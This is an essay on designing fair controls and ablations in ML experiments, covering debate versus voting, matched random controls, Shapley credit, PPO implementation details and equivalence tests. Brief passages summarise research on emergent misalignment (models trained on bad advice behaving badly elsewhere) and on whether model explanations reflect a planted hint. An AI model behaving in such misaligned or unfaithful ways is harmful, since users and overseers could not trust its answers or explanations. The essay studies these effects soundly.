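Debate beats a single answer by more than six points. The original debate paper compared it with a vote over three answers, one per agent. Against that baseline, one round of debate leads by 0.7 points, less than the standard error of about one point. When the vote uses as many answers as the debate, debate trails by 2.1 points after one round and 5.2 after two.

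Later research supports these 2023 results. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of collecting several answers from that of exchanging messages, and found that voting accounted for most of the gain. The vote used the five debaters' first answers, so it required no extra answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averaged results over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer scored 67.0%, the vote 74.7% and the debate 71.5%, so debating lowered the score by about three points compared with voting on the initial answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) is a mild counterexample, in which debate slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

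### Which budget to match

Equal numbers of answers don't mean equal computing, because debaters also read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a conversion. Suppose K agents each write an answer in each of T rounds, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary sample, with the prompt making up the rest. One debate then uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r

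independent samples. The first term counts the answers. The second counts the reading, since in every round after the first, each of the K agents reads K − 1 messages. The debates with nine answers in the table had three agents and three rounds of answers, so k = 9 + 12r. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is 0.5 and an equal-token vote would have 15 samples. The comparison at nine answers therefore gave debate more tokens, and it still lost.

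In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that required combining several facts. They gave each system the same budget of thinking tokens, the ones a model spends on reasoning before it answers, and the multi-agent designs had to divide that budget among their agents. Averaged over four models and two datasets, the single agent scored 41.8% with 1,000 thinking tokens, and the best multi-agent design, debate, scored 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best multi-agent design 42.3%. The single agent's lead shrank from 3 percentage points to 0.3 as the budget grew, so testing only one budget would have been misleading.

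Debate beat the single agent at 100 tokens, 37.0% to 29.0%, but no design could produce useful reasoning with so few tokens. A more interesting exception appeared when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones. A design that passed the problem through a sequence of agents then clearly beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela had predicted something like this. Messages between agents are computed from the context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. But this guarantees the single agent an advantage only if it uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do.

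The budget was also a cap, so the systems could use less. In one comparison with a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens per question as a single agent and about 480 to 570 in the sequential design.

This mismatch does little harm, for a reason Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states as a rule. The rival should get *at least as much* of every matched resource when the claim is that a component helps, and *no more* when the claim is that it doesn't. The single agent used fewer tokens and did about as well or better, which supports the claim that multiple agents weren't needed. The same rule explains why ARC Prize's comparison holds up even though its transformer probably did less computation than HRM.

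A one-sided match is also more practical, because two systems can rarely be matched on everything. The *PACE* framework lists thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of samples and tool calls, and asks researchers to declare before seeing the results which of these they will match.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the published results of nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single pass by one model. In 53 of them, that lead disappeared when the single model could sample repeatedly. Only about 15 of those 53 leads had been clearly larger than chance, so many of them were probably never real. The sample is also slanted, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

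### When an equal budget isn't enough

A component can outperform an alternative that uses as many tokens and still not work as its authors describe. In another experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. All five saw evidence favouring a wrong candidate, and each also saw part of the evidence for the right one, so they needed to pool their evidence. They chose correctly 18.2% of the time when they debated, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 separate calls, which used almost the same number of tokens.

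The apparent benefit of communication may not have come from the content of the messages. In a placebo version, where each message came from a discussion of a different problem, the agents scored 24.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This was still higher than their score with relevant messages, probably because the irrelevant ones disturbed the agents' agreement on the wrong candidate. The placebo used 48% more tokens, so this comparison isn't exact either. A single agent given all the evidence scored 92.5%.

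### Random controls and how to match them

The placebo messages are a random control. In interpretability, researchers usually make a random control by removing or changing a randomly chosen part of a model. This checks that an effect depends on *which* part they picked and not just on how much they disturbed the model. The random part has to be as large as the chosen one, and size can be measured in several ways.

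*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same texts attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one, then extracted the subspace formed by the few directions in which its activations differed most. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout the harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left them at 27.5%.

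The persona subspace passed this test easily, but the test was not very demanding. The activations at each layer have 5,120 dimensions, and the subspace had at most four. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, less than 0.1%, so removing it hardly changes the activation. The persona subspace may contain far more. Nadaf acknowledges that no control was matched for how much the model uses the subspace. A better control would remove directions that the model uses just as heavily for something else, such as writing style.

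A second reason for caution is that the model also stopped learning the narrow bad advice. Removing the subspace may therefore have taken away its ability to play a bad character at all, and Nadaf says the experiment can't rule this out.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The cause was a planted hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In an early test with a different kind of hint, 24 of the model's 476 components accounted for 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same types from the same layers. When Eftekharizadeh scored the effect over the full sequence of tokens, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the effect. The random control was well matched in both cases, but the conclusion depended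 on how the effect was scored.

In a later test on Llama 3.2 3B, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that identified which option the hint had named, then erased it. This changed the explanation more than erasing a random direction typical of the model's activations. But erasing a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Fitting to real activations can apparently find directions that matter to the model in general, even when the labels are scrambled. Comparing against a random direction can't detect this, because a random direction isn't fitted. Erasing the direction fitted to the true labels had a tiny effect, 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint itself.

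Controls can also differ in how large an edit they make. On a smaller Llama model, the fitted direction passed both controls in one test. All the directions had the same length, but the edit along the fitted direction was about three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random one's. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and notes that the larger edit could explain it.

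A real effect can still appear when the control differs only in how prompts and answers are paired. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on one-word answers from a teacher model that had been improved at programming. The prompts were unrelated to programming. Their strictest control kept the same prompts and the same set of words, matched for difficulty, and changed only which word went with which prompt. The model trained on the true pairs solved 51.2% of a set of programming problems, and the control solved 45.9%. The 95% interval for this 5.3-point gain is wide, from 1.2 to 9.6, but differences in vocabulary or amount of training can't explain the gain.

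### When the match decides the verdict

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compares Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma, a version specialised for medicine that scored 8.45 points higher on 1,810 medical exam questions. Transformer layers contain attention weights, which combine information from different positions, and feed-forward weights, which process each position separately. Copying only the feed-forward changes into the original model reproduced 70% of the gain, so one might conclude that the medical training acts mostly through those weights.

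Ten random groups of weights with the same number of parameters as the feed-forward weights kept 81% on average, which makes the feed-forward weights look ordinary. When the random groups were instead matched on the total squared size of the changes, ten of them kept only 56% on average. That makes the feed-forward weights look somewhat special, though their lead is only about 1.4 standard deviations across draws. The paper sensibly concludes that neither result singles out the feed-forward weights as where the specialisation happened.

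It found the same pattern with a medical model based on Qwen2.5, where the feed-forward changes kept 102% of the gain and the two kinds of random group kept 112% and 110%. This comparison is less informative than it seems because feed-forward weights make up 87% of the parameters in question. Any group with the same number of parameters must therefore consist mostly of feed-forward weights, so it can't differ much from the part under test.

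The number of random draws matters too. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared removing all six attention layers from a 24-layer model with removing six random layers. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 7.6 to 625 without the attention layers and to an average of 41,154 without the random layers, so the attention layers seem far less important than average.

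But that average comes from five draws, one of which included the first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged only 350, which would make the attention layers *more* important than average. None of the attention layers is the first layer, so a fairer control would have left the first layer in place in every draw.

The same paper also shows that benchmark accuracy can hide a difference when a model is badly damaged. Removing the model's other 18 layers gave an average accuracy of 20.2%, and removing 18 random layers gave 19.9%, with several scores close to guessing. Perplexity was more than six times as high after the random removals.

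### A protocol for testing one's own pipeline

1. **State the claim so that it could fail.** "The search tool helps because it finds problems with the same solution method" tells you which control to build. "The search tool is important" doesn't.

2. **List what each side gets.** Write down the computing, samples, model size, prompts, tuning and supervision for the pipeline and the control. Decide which to match before seeing any results. If you want to show that your component helps, any remaining difference should favour the control.

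3. **Start with the cheap controls.** Remove the component, then replace it with the simplest thing that fits, then with a random or scrambled version. Some of these are almost free, such as taking a vote over the answers that debaters gave before the debate.

4. **Find a strong rival and someone who wants it to win.** This could be the rival's inventor or a colleague who doubts your component. Give them the same tuning budget and validation data as you had, and let them write their own prompts.

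5. **Count the versions you tried.** If you tested 20 designs and kept the best, the rival deserves a comparable search. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with 20 designs that had no real advantage, ignoring the search produced a false win 24.6% of the time. A stricter procedure that took the search into account reduced this to 2.0%.

6. **Draw random controls several times and report every draw.** Match them on the size of the change they actually make and on how heavily the model uses the part, as well as on the number of parameters or directions. If you fitted the component to labels, fit a control to scrambled labels in the same way.

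7. **Fix the scoring in advance.** Choose the measure, the number of runs and the smallest difference that would matter to you. Then run the final comparison once, on data that neither side used for tuning.

8. **Repeat it elsewhere.** Use at least one other model family and more than one budget. Coin-flip rewards worked on Qwen and failed on OLMo.

9. **Publish what you couldn't match, and say which side it favoured.** Include the prompts, settings and individual answers, so that someone who disagrees with you can build a better rival.

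## What a drop, or no drop, in performance shows

A fair control measures how much the score drops without a given part. The size of the drop also depends on the other parts, so even with perfect matching and no noise, a part with a large drop may not be important and one with no drop may not be useless.

### Two pipelines with the same gain

Two hypothetical pipelines each add two parts, A and B, to a plain language model, and each raises the share of problems solved from 40% to 62%.

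| Version | Redundant parts | Parts that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 60% | 41% |
| B only | 60% | 40% |
| Both parts | 62% | 62% |

The redundant parts might be two search tools that mostly find the same worked solutions. Removing either one lowers the score only from 62 to 60, so an ablation table would make both look nearly worthless. But adding either one to the plain model raises the score from 40 to 60, and an engineer who deleted both because of the table would lose all 22 points. A small drop shows that the pipeline performs nearly as well without the part, perhaps because another part does the same job. Removing parts in pairs as well as singly would reveal this, though it takes 45 extra runs for a pipeline with ten parts.

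Two parts of a pipeline may need each other. For example, part A might write tests for a computer program, and part B might repair programs that fail them. Removing A lowers the score by 22 points, and removing B lowers it by 21. These drops total 43 points, almost twice the pipeline's whole gain, so they can't be shares of it. Testing each part alone would wrongly suggest that neither matters much, because A alone adds one point and B alone adds none. A similar problem caused the dispute over steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where good directions looked useless when paired with bad labels.

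The interaction between two parts is the score with both, minus the score with A only, minus the score with B only, plus the score with neither. It is −18 points for the redundant parts and +21 for the parts that need each other. It can't be calculated from a table of single removals, which leaves out the version with neither part. Krishnamachari makes the same criticism of experiments that vary one factor at a time and recommends a factorial design, which tests every combination. With n parts that are either present or absent, this takes 2ⁿ versions, so five parts need 32 and ten need 1,024.

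### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a gain among the parts that produced it. Imagine adding the parts one at a time in every possible order. A part's credit is the average rise in the score at the moment it joins:

credit of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v is the score. With two parts, each weight is ½. Each redundant part gets (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 points. In the pipeline whose parts need each other, A gets (1 + 22) / 2 = 11.5 and B gets (0 + 21) / 2 = 10.5. The credits add up to 22 in both pipelines.

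Two pipelines with opposite structures can give almost the same Shapley credits. An engineer can't tell from a credit of 11 points whether deleting the part would lower performance by 2 points or 22. The Shapley value divides the gain fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of any particular change.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, found both patterns in real systems. They studied which abilities reinforcement learning had improved in agents that answer questions by reasoning and searching Wikipedia. For each answer, they divided four jobs between the trained agent and the version from before that training: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query and writing the final answer. They tested all 16 ways of dividing the jobs on 1,000 factual questions.

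The table shows points gained or lost for two of the models. The "alone" column shows the effect of giving one job to the trained agent and leaving the rest to the original. The "removed" column shows the change from the fully trained agent when one job goes back to the original. Adding up the interaction terms in the paper gives the "removed" values.

| Job | Llama 3B, alone | Removed | Shapley | Qwen 3B, alone | Removed | Shapley |
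|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.1 | 25.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Decision | −2.5 | 19.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Query | 2.4 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Final answer | 7.0 | 17.8 | 10.8 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 74.3 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 14.1 | 19.5 |

Llama's trained reasoning added almost nothing alone, but removing it eliminated 25.7 points of the 31.6-point total gain. Qwen's trained abilities overlapped, so each added more alone than was lost when it was removed. Some of the interaction between abilities may come from the method, since each model had to continue text it would not have written.

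Shapley credits also depend on the scoring rule. On a larger Qwen model, the final answer's share of the gain fell from 38% to −5% when the researchers stopped requiring an exact match, so training had mostly taught that model the expected answer format. Chandradevan and colleagues advise reading the credits together with the interaction terms.

Shapley credits can be more useful than single removals. *SkillShapley* (2026) ranked the steps in written instructions for AI agents by several methods, including removing one step at a time, and then deleted the top-ranked steps. Performance fell fastest with the Shapley ranking. This might be because two steps that can substitute for each other both look worthless when removed one at a time.

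A component can also help in one combination and hurt in another, but noise can produce the same pattern. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language-model agent. Instructions for structured reasoning lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217 when the agent had only tools, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when it also had planning and reflection. But the score of 0.254 came from a single run, and the same version averaged only 0.170 over ten runs, so most of that rise may have been luck. A model with a fixed effect for each addition and no interactions explained 92% of the variation among the 32 scores.

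### PPO and its implementation details

The classic factorial test of this kind is *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). It concerns PPO and TRPO, reinforcement-learning algorithms that limit how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. TRPO imposes an explicit constraint, while the newer PPO uses clipping, as GRPO does. Researchers widely credited PPO's better results to clipping, but Engstrom and colleagues noticed that the standard PPO program also contained nine details that the PPO paper had barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate (the size of each update).

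They tested both algorithms with and without these details on three simulated walking and hopping robots, training at least 80 agents for each score. These are the average rewards:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

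In the usual comparison, PPO with the implementation details beats plain TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points. Most of that improvement came from the details. Averaged over the two possible orders of adding the details and switching algorithms, the details account for 408, 397 and 288 points, and the choice of algorithm accounts for 93, 73 and −68.

The algorithm still mattered on some tasks. On Walker2d, PPO beat TRPO by 242 points with the implementation details and lost by 56 without them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat the full PPO by 224 points, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Engstrom and colleagues write that the core algorithm seemed to make no significant difference once the details were equal, which is too strong a claim for Humanoid. That comparison also favored TRPO, because the team searched for its best set of details and added a new detail, while PPO used the published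 set.

They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best implementation details to use without it. This version scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly more than full PPO, and 2,371 on Hopper, slightly less. On Walker2d it scored 2,867, which was 425 less than full PPO. Clipping was therefore unnecessary for good performance on two of the three tasks, but it may have helped on Walker2d.

### When the rest was tuned around the part

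Developers usually choose a pipeline's settings while all of its parts are in place. If someone then removes a part and keeps the old settings, some of the drop in performance may come from settings that no longer suit the pipeline.

Suppose a pipeline scores 62%, falls to 50% without one part, and recovers to 59% after someone retunes the rest. An operator would lose 12 points if the part broke, but the developers would have lost only 3 by building the pipeline without it. A claim that the part is a good idea should rest on the 3-point drop. The comparison is fair only if the full pipeline gets as many rounds of tuning as the reduced one.

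When Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of PPO's implementation details, they retuned the learning rate for each. In their main experiment, the best rate on Walker2d was 0.0004 with the details and 0.0001 without them. Using 0.0004 for both would have made the details look more valuable than they were.

Removing a component can also remove something unrelated that the rest of the pipeline needs. In Liu's experiment, tool use got by far the most credit. But the instructions for using tools also included the command for submitting a final answer, so agents without tools had no proper way to submit one. As Liu acknowledges, some of the credit given to tools belongs to that command.

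Inside a trained network, retuning is less useful, because retraining the other parts would change the network that the researcher wants to understand. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, keep everything else fixed and tune the replacement instead. They replace the part's output with the same constant for every input, chosen to do the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

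M(x) is the network's normal output for input x, M(x, a) is its output when the part's value is fixed at a, and L measures how much the two differ. The value a* is found by starting from the part's average value and adjusting it gradually.

They argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information the part computed about the input, which is the loss a researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a part tracks the names in a sentence, a value copied from another sentence could make later layers respond as if different people were present. The best constant minimizes spoofing.

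No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and the part's average value are both constants, so neither can do less. If the replacement is a value taken at random from other inputs, its expected damage is an average over the damage each value would do as a constant, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best of those values.

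Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the network should complete with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using a random value and 33% as much as using the average value. The usual methods therefore made a typical component look three to nine times as important as it was. Deleting Coconut's hidden steps probably also exaggerated their importance for arithmetic.

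A researcher could apply the same idea to a whole pipeline by replacing a search tool with the best fixed set of three worked solutions, shown with every problem. If the score didn't drop, choosing examples for each problem would be adding nothing. But the rest of the network or pipeline can't adapt to the change, so even optimal ablation doesn't show how well a system designed without the part would do.

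### Failing to find a difference

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. A non-significant result is expected when the component has no effect but also, as Krishnamachari points out, when there are too few runs. An ablation with three runs per version will nearly always find no significant difference unless the effect is very large. Researchers still often report a non-significant result by writing that the component "makes no difference".

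No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. The researcher must choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points. In the standard procedure, which *Equivalence Tests* describes, an equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero, and tries to reject this assumption with two one-sided tests, one for each direction.

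Running both tests at the 5% level gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5% because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once. Krishnamachari recommends a stricter 95% interval.

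Suppose the margin is 5 points either way. These are some possible 90% intervals for the difference between two versions:

| Interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to +3 | Equivalent |
| +1 to +4 | Different, but by too little to matter |
| −3 to +8 | Undecided |
| +6 to +12 | Different by more than the margin |

Intervals of −2 to +3 and −3 to +8 would both be "not significant" in an ordinary test, but only the first is good evidence that the part can be removed. Narrow intervals require a lot of data. If each version solves about half of its problems and the two are tested on separate sets, each version needs at least 540 problems for the interval to stay within 5 points of zero, even when the observed difference is exactly zero. Testing both versions on the same problems usually reduces this number.

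### A learned corrector and a scripted retreat

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied these rules to a simulated robot arm. A trained model controlled the arm using camera images and a written instruction. The researchers added a monitor to detect when the arm had stalled and a small network, the corrector, to take over for 40 steps before returning control to the model. They had trained the corrector on rescues planned by a program with full access to the simulator.

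When the task was to hit a block with a hammer, the whole pipeline raised the success rate by 13.5 points over 972 pairs of runs (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). Of the runs that failed without the pipeline, 63.5% succeeded with it. But the model's actions are partly random, and 43.2% of failed runs also succeeded when the researchers repeated them from the same starting scene. So about two thirds of the runs that the pipeline appeared to rescue would have succeeded without the corrector.

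This placebo doesn't reduce the 13.5 points, because repeating runs also turns some successes into failures. If b is the success rate without the corrector, ρ the share of failures it rescues and β the share of successes it spoils, then

net gain = ρ(1 − b) − βb.

With a baseline success rate of b = 0.54, the corrector turns 63.5% of failures into successes and 29.1% of successes into failures, a net gain of 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.135. Simply repeating the runs, which serves as the placebo, gives 0.432 × 0.46 − 0.368 × 0.54 = 0. The placebo therefore changes the explanation for the gain, but the gain is still 0.135.

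For the substitution test, the researchers replaced the monitor with a timer and the corrector with a script that moved the arm back to where it had been 120 steps earlier. Success rose by 15.3 points. Pausing the arm or making the same fixed movement every time changed success by less than two points, so the interruption alone didn't explain the gain.

Sheng and colleagues set a margin of 5 points in advance for calling the script and the corrector equally good. The script's final success rate was 0.7 points higher, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +4.0, which is within the margin. But the success rate without any intervention had varied by up to 14.5 points between batches of runs with identical code, so they also compared how much each method had improved on the baseline in its own batch. That interval extended beyond the margin. After a further planned round, only one of four intervals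 was within it, so they report "no difference detected" and do not claim equivalence.

The five-point margin was also generous. It is 37% of the corrector's total gain, so learning could have accounted for more than a third of that gain even if the equivalence test had succeeded. The results still give no reason to prefer the corrector, even though it had the advantage of tuning on development runs while the script inherited its settings. The two may also have behaved similarly, since the rescues used for training included retreats and the corrector could have learned to retreat as well.

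Their component ablations did produce equivalence verdicts. For example, replacing the monitor with a timer lowered performance by an average of 2.2 points over three tasks. The 90% interval was within the margin but excluded zero, so the monitor probably helped a little. However, averaging over the tasks made equivalence easier to reach, because the deployed corrector had shown no clear benefit on two of them, and removing one part can't lower performance much where the whole pipeline gains little. On one of those two tasks, using the timer still lowered performance by 4.8 points.

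### Significant drops that don't rank the parts

When every removal causes a significant drop, readers tend to assume that the part whose removal causes the largest drop matters most. In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) checked this assumption for a system that does machine-learning research and writes papers about it. They removed four parts in turn: a permanent record of hypotheses and evidence, a separate controller, access to outside tools, and a procedure for learning from failures. They ran the system with three different models on ten research topics, and four language models scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10.

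Removing either the record or the tools lowered the average score by 1.13 points. Removing the controller lowered it by 1.12, and removing the failure procedure lowered it by 0.87. All four drops were significant after correction for testing several parts. The researchers found no significant differences among the drops. Even the largest gap, 0.27 points, had a p-value of 0.17 before correction. The failure procedure may matter less than the other parts, but these data can't establish that, or that all four matter equally, since nobody ran an equivalence test.

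Comparing the p-values, which were below 0.001 for the tools drop and 0.007 for the failure procedure drop, doesn't test whether one drop is larger than the other. Picking the largest of several noisy drops also tends to exaggerate its size, just as picking the best of many noisy agent scaffolds exaggerated its performance in code evolution.

Woo and colleagues say that the ablations support "separable contributions", but the drops add up to 4.25 points. The full system averaged about 4.6 on a scale that starts at 1, so all four parts together can't have added more than 3.6 points. On these averages, at least some of the parts must depend on one another, as the invented tools for testing and repairing programs do.

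### Tasks, models and budgets

A drop measured in one setting may shrink, disappear or reverse in another. Removing YouRA's controller lowered the score by 1.82 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the system, but by 0.35 with the newer Sonnet 4.6. All four drops were smallest with Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because a better model can do some of the missing part's work. The individual figures are rough because each model was tested on ten topics.

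In Liu's experiment, adding reflection to a Llama 8B agent that already had tools lowered its average score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten runs. The same change raised a Llama 70B agent's score from 0.369 to 0.441. The 70B result is weaker evidence because it comes from one run of 100 questions, but a team that had tested only the 8B model would have had no reason to expect an improvement.

The training method can matter as much as the model. Chandradevan and colleagues studied a Qwen 7B search agent trained with GRPO and attributed 40% of the improvement to its reasoning. For the same model trained with PPO, they attributed −27% to reasoning and 77% to the decision whether to search. The PPO agent had learned to use all four of its permitted searches on almost every question. The researchers set that limit, and a different one might have changed the percentages again.

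Sheng and colleagues tested the robot's corrector on three more tasks, using 972 pairs of runs for each, and detected no gain on any of them. The scripted retreat didn't clearly help there either. Their finding that a simple retreat does about as well as a learned corrector therefore rests on one task, one robot model and one simulator. It is weak evidence about tasks where the robot can't recover just by going back to an earlier position.
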